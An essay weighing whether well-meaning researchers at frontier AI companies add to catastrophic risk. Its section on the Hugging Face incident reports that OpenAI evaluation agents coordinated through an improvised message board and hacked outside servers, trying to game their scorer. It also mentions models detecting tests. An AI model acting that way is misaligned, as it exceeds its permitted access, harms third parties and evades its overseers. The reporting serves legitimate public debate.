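# Good intentions and catastrophic AI risk: how well-meaning researchers can add to a danger none of them wants

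## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers who build advanced AI often say they do it to benefit humanity, and many also say the technology could end in catastrophe. Whether good motives keep such researchers from adding to the danger depends partly on an ethical question, what they owe to people outside their company, and partly on a factual one, how their work changes the odds of catastrophe.

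The companies building AI see both benefits and dangers in it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits everyone. When its rival Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, the founders told investors that they had set up the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). In the same filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the company's own people share that worry, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

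In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, two colleagues who were staying publicly backed his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make those outcomes less likely. The same week, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit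 safety team to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Some critics see these warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The share filing is weak evidence against them, since a company going public has to list anything that might hurt investors. The staff statements are stronger evidence, though they are still only statements. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of getting through alive. *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026), which includes his post, asked whether he would do so once the company went public. The worry also predates the share sales. In a 2022 survey cited in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), the typical machine-learning researcher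 put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. All these percentages are personal judgements about an event with no precedent, so "more than 10%" is best understood to mean "I am seriously worried".

According to Marks, developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Only the belief about rivals could justify the work to an outsider, and much of the debate is about whether it does.

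### The terms

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. One example would be an engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, started by someone who had an AI model's help in designing the pathogen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The paper traces the danger to four sources: people who use AI to do harm on purpose, competition that pushes developers into releasing unsafe systems, accidents of the kind that happen in complex organisations, and AI systems that their makers cannot control. Only the first requires anyone to intend harm, so the other three would remain even if every AI researcher meant well.

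A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and data, is an AI company but not a frontier one.

*Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more. One example is Coxon's field, pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. A researcher who improves that stage makes the next model stronger. *Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI, for instance, has built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert staff when the model is doing something dangerous. One project can be both kinds of research, because capabilities research is defined by its result and safety research by its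 aim.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In a well-known failure, an AI playing a boat-racing video game learned to collect the same targets over and over for points and never finished the course. Marks thinks developers can still only "nudge" models towards better behaviour and cannot reliably align them.

A *race* is a contest in which each developer gains by moving faster and taking less care than its rivals. Suppose one company spends three extra months testing a model. A competitor that skips the tests sells first and gets the customers and money to train its next model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off.

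An *externality* is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. An example involving AI occurred in July 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the protections in customers' versions. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent (a model working by itself through many steps) had to attack a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI's models had never solved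 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did instead. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that on July 8 an agent with an impossible task had left a message for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

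Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge any flag. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues to how the scoring worked. Using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, they ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Several wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the company concedes that the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

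The accounts differ a little on the agents' aim. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on getting the test's solutions out of Hugging Face's database. METR reviewed some 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI and concluded that the agents aimed more to learn about the scorer than to steal answers. On either account, nobody at OpenAI ordered or wanted an attack. The company's own security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

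Hugging Face had to deal with much of the damage. Its staff worked around the clock, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to change their access tokens and check their accounts. Neither the staff nor the users had any say in how OpenAI ran its test. The harm was far from catastrophic, but OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because it showed that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

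### Motive, effect and blame

People arguing about AI researchers often confuse three questions: whether the researcher means well, whether the work raises or lowers the risk, and whether the researcher is to blame. Answering one doesn't answer the others, and the three are quite clearly separate in the Hugging Face case.

The motive is the easiest part of the question. OpenAI says its staff ran the tests to find out what protection the world would need from their models, and it would be hard to find a better reason to have an AI practise hacking.

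Effect is harder to judge. The tests led directly to a break-in at another company. They also exposed weaknesses that OpenAI then spent money to address. It paused some training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. If a worse accident would otherwise have happened later, with a more capable model, the tests may have lowered the risk overall. Any judgement about effect has to compare what happened with a guess about what would have happened without the tests, because nobody can observe that.

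Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what else they could have done. A driver who never checks the mirror can wish everyone on the road well and still be at fault. OpenAI's report contains evidence that could support a charge of carelessness. As early as late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. The company already had chain-of-thought monitors but was not running them on these tests. Its later checks suggest that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In OpenAI's favour, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and the company published the embarrassing parts itself. METR's report cannot settle whether OpenAI was careless,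 because the company's handling of the warnings was outside the agreed scope of METR's review. The public therefore has mostly OpenAI's word for who saw what in May. Even a firm verdict on the company would not settle how much of the fault belongs to any one engineer, which is a problem for theories of shared responsibility.

Other combinations of motive and effect are just as possible. Someone who takes a safety job only for the salary may lower the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes a biology model to speed up medicine and so makes it available to someone who wants a weapon. They point out that one such team is enough, even if every other group thinks the release is a mistake.

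### Four positions and what divides them

Some researchers join frontier companies, or stay at them, because they expect powerful AI to arrive no matter who builds it and think it will be safer if careful people build it. Others refuse to work there and urge colleagues to leave, because they think the work speeds up the race whatever the worker's intentions. Another group wants governments and companies to change the rules for everyone, because they think no one person or company can stop the race by dropping out. And some people reject the charge that well-meaning researchers are adding to a catastrophic risk, because they think the danger is remote or exaggerated, or that AI's benefits will outweigh it.

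The camps overlap. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Marks signed it and still does safety research at Anthropic.

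Much of the disagreement is about facts. People who reject the charge dispute the size of the risk. For those who accept that the risk is serious, much depends on whether one person's work matters. If a company can fill a post in a few weeks with someone just as able, one researcher's decision to take or refuse the job barely changes the speed of the race. If a few talented people do make a difference, joining could do more good and also more harm. Safety researchers may also hasten the catastrophe they fear, because making a model reliably do what its users want also makes it a better product.

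Working at a company may also change a researcher's good motives, perhaps without the researcher noticing, after some years of high pay, deadlines and like-minded colleagues. The last dispute is over whether the researchers who resigned or spoke out, and the companies that paused, changed anything beyond their own part in the race.

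## The case for joining the companies that build AI

People who join a frontier company to make AI safer believe that powerful AI is coming anyway. They also believe that safety research needs the most capable models, which only a few companies have, and that a careful company near the front can persuade its rivals to adopt better practices and eventually help improve the law. If all of this is true, researchers who stay away because they are worried about AI leave the work to people who are less concerned about safety.

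### Someone will build it

Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that nobody can keep powerful AI from arriving. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He wrote that building it takes little more than data and computing power, so if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

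He did leave room for going a little slower. If democracies denied their adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them, they would gain a few years' lead and could use some of it to build more carefully. But they would need the lead first, so this is also an argument for moving fast enough to get one. People who favour caution can therefore end up working hard on the next model.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was quitting a foundation where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years. He was leaving to help write the "constitution" of Anthropic's model Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants it to have. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he doesn't think better medicine and faster growth currently justify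 that risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it instead.

One answer is that a developer that wants all developers to stop should itself stop. Carlsmith replies that this works only among developers who would stop if the others did, and some have made it fairly clear that they would continue regardless. That seems right, but the value of stopping also depends on how far behind those developers are. If they were two years behind, a halt among the rest could still provide up to two more years.

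### Safety research needs the best models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company trains frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers can't learn much about catching a deceptive AI, for example, from a model too weak to deceive anyone. Some safety methods also fail on small models. "Debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, requires models that are able to argue. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing proof. This research can involve looking inside a model or retraining it, which requires much more access than an ordinary customer has.

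Anthropic admitted that this creates "a difficult trade-off". Research done for safety might bring dangerous systems sooner, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded people studying models far behind the frontier. The company promised to balance these risks. Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his notes on the document. He objected that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of which he expected to push it to move faster. He added that it had not explained why other companies would take notice of its safety work.

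It is also unclear how much of this research requires a job at a frontier company. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered "AI control", the design of safeguards meant to work even when a model is trying to get around them. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside, though only because OpenAI gave METR's staff access. In November 2026 Amodei proposed giving independent auditors "employee-like access" to AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). If Congress adopted that idea, one of the better reasons for joining these companies would become weaker.

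### A careful leader can move the others

Amodei and others at Anthropic hope to turn the race into a "race to the top". They hope that when one company publishes its safety rules, customers, recruits and politicians will come to expect the same from every company, and rivals will have to match it or look reckless. Amodei gives Claude's constitution as an example. Anthropic publishes it, so anyone can criticise it or compare it with other companies' versions, and he would like the companies to compete to write the best one.

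A leading company can also tell lawmakers what works. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. He had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy that when a company writes a fixed list of requirements, the least important ones can take up 95% of the effort. So Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, intending the disclosures to provide evidence for better-aimed rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and he asked for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block a model's release.

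A company with that much influence can weaken a law as well as improve it. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about a tougher California bill in 2024, which the governor then vetoed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

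### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith agrees with much of what his opponents say. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems solve the problem for us, possibly while some of them are working against us. He believes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let any company build superintelligence given what we know now.

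He joined because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can test alignment methods on the newest models, publish the results, show the public when models behave alarmingly, and argue for regulation with inside knowledge. When he pictures the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. He also sees a weakness in that exercise, because it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. A large share of the field's safety talent works there, and those people might do more good spread among governments, nonprofits and other companies.

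Carlsmith doesn't think that judging a company to be good or bad settles whether a particular person should work there. As a rough rule, a new employee adds to whatever the company is already doing, so people who join a harmful company should expect to do harm. But some jobs can counteract that harm. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

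His own job might not be one of the useful ones, because better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that ignore them. He gives this objection some weight, but answers that an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if people gave it the wrong instructions, just as King Midas got exactly what he asked for.

One reader said the post reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another answered that Carlsmith just weighs the same considerations differently. That is fair, but Carlsmith weighs them mostly by intuition. He gives no estimate of how much Anthropic speeds up the race or how much its safety work lowers the risk.

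### Which jobs, and who disagrees

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, offers practical guidance in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024). Its recommendation is "it's complicated". Its advisers favour technical safety research, AI governance research, writing and running a company's safety policies, and security work to prevent model theft. They think people in these jobs can lower the risk even at a company that raises it overall.

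They warn against nearly every other job unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. The warning covers research on more powerful models, sales, marketing, fundraising, personnel and operations, because such work mainly helps the company succeed and so brings powerful AI sooner. They guess that securing a dangerous model, unlike doing the company's publicity, is useful no matter who owns it.

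80,000 Hours thought that, among capabilities jobs, scaling up models sped up AI development the most, and refining them after their main training sped it up less. That ranking is less convincing now, because since late 2024 companies have got much of their progress from reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that comes after pretraining. The advisers also mention that delay could backfire, because if chips keep piling up while research stands still, the eventual jump in ability could be larger and more sudden. They don't accept the argument that someone else would do the job anyway as an excuse for harmful work.

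80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, the new name of the foundation Carlsmith left. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and much of the advice is unflattering to the companies. But agreement among these people is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

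The experts 80,000 Hours consulted were less in agreement. For its *Anonymous advice*, which seems to predate the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied. Three came close to a flat no, and one of them called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI so that a friendlier company develops it first. A fourth was sceptical by default. Two others thought safety-minded people worry too much about capabilities work, since one more engineer adds little to a field with billions of dollars in funding.

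The remaining five wanted to know more about the job. One approved of junior technical posts, where people learn a lot without speeding up AI development much, but not of raising money or creating hype. Another was mainly worried about published work that makes large models cheaper to train. A third thought the main danger was distrust among the leading companies, and would accept capabilities work from someone who could noticeably reduce that distrust.

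The two sides disagree about how much safety is lost when human-level AI arrives sooner. One opponent gave the example of a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without such AI to study and 10 years with it, in a world where someone fatally misuses the AI five years after it arrives. At a steady pace, researchers would solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years of work beforehand, and any speed-up in AI development would shorten that time. An expert on the other side doubted that losing time now matters much for safety, compared with having more worried people in influential posts at the critical moment. Neither had data, and the answers mostly show that well-informed people who share the same fear can come to opposite conclusions about the same job.

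### Each founding added a competitor

The main objection to this case comes from the companies' history. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't trust Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Altman had written to Musk that people probably couldn't stop AI, and that if they couldn't, someone other than Google should build it first. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours connects the split to differences over safety. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, cofounded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to make safe superintelligence its only product so that commercial pressure would not interfere.

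The founders all meant to make AI safer, but each time they added one more company trying to build it. The argument that a careful group should build AI because its rivals are less careful can be repeated indefinitely. Two groups that distrust each other can both make it sincerely, and a third can then make it about both of them.

Safety-minded researchers also produced some of the most important knowledge behind the AI race. By Anthropic's own account, several of its future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which let developers predict how much better a model gets as they make it larger and train it on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model of 2020. They had a safety motive, which was to study how an AI that could read and write handles human values. But anyone with money could also use the laws to predict what they would get by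 spending it on larger models. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI.

### What rivals have copied

Defenders reply that critics are comparing the present with a world in which nobody raced, which was never a real option. They argue that Google would have continued alone if OpenAI hadn't existed, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would still be building AI if Anthropic didn't exist. 80,000 Hours points out that adding a company doesn't necessarily speed up AI development either, because companies compete for the same chips, researchers and investors. That is plausible when chips are scarce, but less so when a new company attracts money that would otherwise have gone outside AI.

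They also point to safety practices that spread between companies. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Within a year OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced both. The timing is consistent with that, but Anthropic wasn't solely responsible. METR had helped to develop the idea, and the British government was asking companies for such policies before its AI summit that November.

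Another example is Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. Amodei says other companies have since adopted parts of it. They had a business reason to, because the method needs less human feedback.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step, as Deutscher reported. Delay costs money, so these decisions count for more than a policy document. But OpenAI had probably made its decision before Anthropic's announcement, because a company can hardly copy such a decision in a few hours.

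Amodei does not expect good examples to be enough. He wrote in January that the worst companies can endanger everyone no matter how well the best ones behave, and that he saw no solution except legislation.

### What the case depends on

The argument from rivals depends on the claim that they can't be slowed, and Amodei has become less sure of that claim. In September 2026 he called for slowing AI down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reports that Amodei's November essay asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on all of Anthropic's competitors, and presents this as an update of his doctrine. If a law could slow everyone down, "someone else will build it" would be a much weaker reason to build AI. It may still be a reason to join a safety team while there is no such law.

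The case also depends on the safety problem being hard but solvable. Anthropic set out three possibilities in 2023. If alignment is easy, catastrophe was never likely and a careful company makes little difference. If it is hard but manageable, good research at the frontier could decide the outcome. If it is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove it and warn the world, but by then its own models will have helped bring the danger closer. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problem, and that if they can't, things look "rather grim for everyone".

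Even then, the company has to stay careful when that becomes very expensive, and companies have already weakened some of their promises. Carlsmith is wary of hopeful stories in which Anthropic cripples its business for safety. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no other company does, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

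## The case for refusing to take part

People refuse to work at frontier companies for different reasons. Some think almost any job there brings dangerous AI closer. Some object to safety teams in particular, because the teams' good reputation helps the company hire and lobby. Others say nobody has the right to risk people's lives without their consent. Still others think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so even a careful company will fail.

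People on both sides tend to treat these objections as one, but they need different answers. The objection about speed wouldn't apply to a safety researcher whose work never sped up AI, but that researcher could still be part of a gamble the public never agreed to.

### Nearly every job helps the company move faster

A frontier company's main output is more capable models, and nearly all its employees help to produce them. This is obvious for engineers and fairly obvious for recruiters, but controversial for safety researchers. Critics include safety researchers because the company decides which research gets staff and computing power, and because a researcher who refuses to do capabilities work still can't stop colleagues from using a safety result to build a better product.

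Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told safety-minded staff to quit. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks one worried person can't change a company of a thousand people that has duties to its investors. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, which was still small enough for them to shape. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT came out, because the companies then had a valuable product and a method that worked.

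The argument succeeds only if a safety job does more harm by speeding up AI than good by making it safer. Defenders of these jobs point out that even a tiny improvement would be worth having. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of aligning the first superintelligence, and one more researcher raises it to 20.01%. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800,000 lives on average. But if the same job also brings superintelligence a little closer, and the lost time lowers the chance by 0.02 percentage points, the researcher has done harm overall. Nobody can measure effects this small, so people guess the numbers based on what they already believe about the companies.

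The best reply to the case for refusing is that somebody has to apply alignment methods to the models. Critics answer that the engineers who train the models could follow a good published method themselves. That seems plausible for a finished method, but less so for research that still needs testing on unreleased models.

One reader asked Elmore what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left and less worried people took their places. She thought "almost nothing would change at the labs". That answer weakens the objection that these jobs speed up AI, because if the staff's leaving would change almost nothing, they can't be adding much speed. Another reader wondered why, in that case, the companies paid them so well. A third suggested that they help to build lucrative products without making the company any safer. That may be right, but it would mean that their leaving would change something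 at the labs, contrary to Elmore's answer.

Elmore's main reason, though, is that she thinks these jobs keep people quiet, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to be hired later or don't want to fall out with friends. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a job at a frontier company can also give people more expertise and a better platform. The warnings from Hubinger and Marks partly support him, since both men were still working at Anthropic when they gave them, though they were responding to Coxon's resignation.

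Some people take a job at a frontier company so that they can raise the alarm if it does something terrible. Critics see practical obstacles to this plan. Companies are likely to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a new employee may never see it. Someone who goes public once is unlikely to have access to such information again, so they have to choose the moment well. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, and a person waiting for conclusive evidence could wait too long.

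### Safety teams lend the company a good name

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, objects to safety jobs at frontier companies even when the people in them are sincere. He argues that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. This can happen even when the safety research is good, and good research may be better publicity than bad research.

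Coxon's own career is an example. According to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. His research there was on pretraining. This is what Ellen was worried about, though one case can't show how common it is.

Ellen also blamed the people who send recruits to these companies. In 2023 he complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, which described posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Some of these posts were in IT support and product engineering. 80,000 Hours took down one listing. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours later replied that work at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers, though the organisation's August 2024 guide was more cautious.

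Ellen's argument works only if companies would find it noticeably harder to hire and lobby without their safety staff. One reader doubted this, arguing that if a worried researcher turns down a safety job, the company will hire someone less able and less worried, and its safety team will look nearly as good in its publicity. Ellen answered that people should think about the decision collectively, since a protest also achieves little if only one person turns up. He argued that if career advisers and the whole AI safety community withdrew their support, a company couldn't easily replace it, and he said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs.

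His argument is therefore stronger against organisations that recommend these jobs than against a single applicant. It also overlooks the damage that safety staff can do to a company's image. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence reflects poorly on the company, although such honesty might also attract idealists.

### Gambling with other people's lives

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and thinks Altman has the stronger duty to hold back. Nobody has a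 reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model, that risk extends to all of humanity, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk.

The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because five minutes is a small reward. If a passenger were bleeding to death, jumping the bridge might be reasonable, and many people at AI companies think they are on the way to curing diseases. A driver who lands the jump has still taken the risk, so the fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that August doesn't show that the release was safe. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, but even after the test they wrote that more work on the question was "highly desirable".

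Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. But a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He is wary of relying on this calculation because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

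He puts the current risk in double digits and thinks developers should have to prove him wrong before they release anything. He doesn't believe their tests can do that, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well until it is over. Coxon supports part of this argument, having told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models recognise when someone is testing them and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work.

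The demand for consent is harder to defend. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that if everyone could veto a large project, technological progress would stop. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

Aviation shows why he had to give up the individual veto. People who live under a flight path never agreed to have aircraft overhead, and some have died when one crashed. Yet few people think flying is immoral. The risk to each resident is tiny, long experience shows how tiny, and governments can ground an aircraft that proves unsafe. They grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, which was too late for the victims but still possible because the crashes left governments intact.

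Amodei once told Congress that AI models would soon be like cars or aeroplanes, useful machines that "can be lethal if designed badly or misused". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt, found this disingenuous. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, they argue that the comparison is misleading given his own estimate of the risk, since no airline could sell tickets for a flight with even a 10% chance of crashing.

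Vaccine trials are closer to what Häggström wants. Volunteers learn the risks, sign a form and can drop out. An ethics committee approves the plan, researchers start with a few people, and independent monitors can recommend stopping. A live vaccine can occasionally spread to someone who didn't consent, but the trial exposes mainly the volunteers, and a committee has considered the danger to others beforehand. AI companies also test before release, but they can't be sure that the tests will endanger only people who agreed to the risk. Hugging Face's staff and users, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

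It is reasonable to ask that someone answerable to the public approve the risk, on good evidence that it is small, but not that every person agree to it. Frontier AI didn't meet that standard in June 2026, when Amodei was still asking for the government to have power to block a release. The argument depends on the risk being substantial, so someone who estimates it at one in a billion has little reason to put it to a public vote.

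AI developers' best reply is that the public faces the danger whether or not they take part. If someone will build dangerous AI anyway, people may prefer that a better developer do it, even one they didn't choose. Häggström thinks this explains what the companies are doing but doesn't excuse it. In his view, a company that races because others will, and because racing is profitable, helps produce the result everyone fears. He criticizes the companies' leaders, though, not an engineer who worked on one part of GPT-5.

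### Careful builders would fail too

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race to superintelligence, because an AI doesn't automatically take on its builders' preferences. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its makers intend. Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error, but an error with superintelligence could kill everyone. They compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who ignored their safety manual but at least had one, and whose reactor was well understood.

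Hubinger accepts part of this. He said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he also wrote it was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. But having no plan yet is different from having "almost no chance of success", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, and their argument depends on something close to that stronger claim. If careful work had even a 10% chance of succeeding and careless work had none, it would matter a great deal who was doing it.

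The case depends most on the premise that developers can't learn enough from weaker systems to get the first superintelligence right. Critics reply that AI improves in steps, so each new model gives researchers another chance to find out what goes wrong, and that today's models mostly do what people ask. In his April 2025 exchange with Elmore, Cotton-Barratt thought current systems and their near successors looked "pretty safe", but that was more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares can also answer that a model too weak to overpower anyone provides limited evidence about one that could. That is a fair point, but it doesn't give them a test that anyone could run in advance.

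Some people accused of adding to the danger find the charge hard to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate most jobs, complain that their critics have no standard argument to respond to. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think most of the builders are wicked. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they put more weight on ordinary failings, such as wishful thinking about a favourite idea and getting used to danger. In their example, anaesthetists wanted their patients to live, but from the 1950s they accepted a death rate of between 1 and 10 per 10,000 patients for more than two decades, thinking it was already good. The rate later fell about a hundredfold, after the profession adopted some simple monitoring standards.

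Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have got used to a much higher risk than structural engineers accept. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years. The low end of Amodei's estimate, 10%, is ten thousand times that. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because engineers calculate theirs and Amodei's is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having only a guess ought to make people more worried, because the true risk could just as well be higher.

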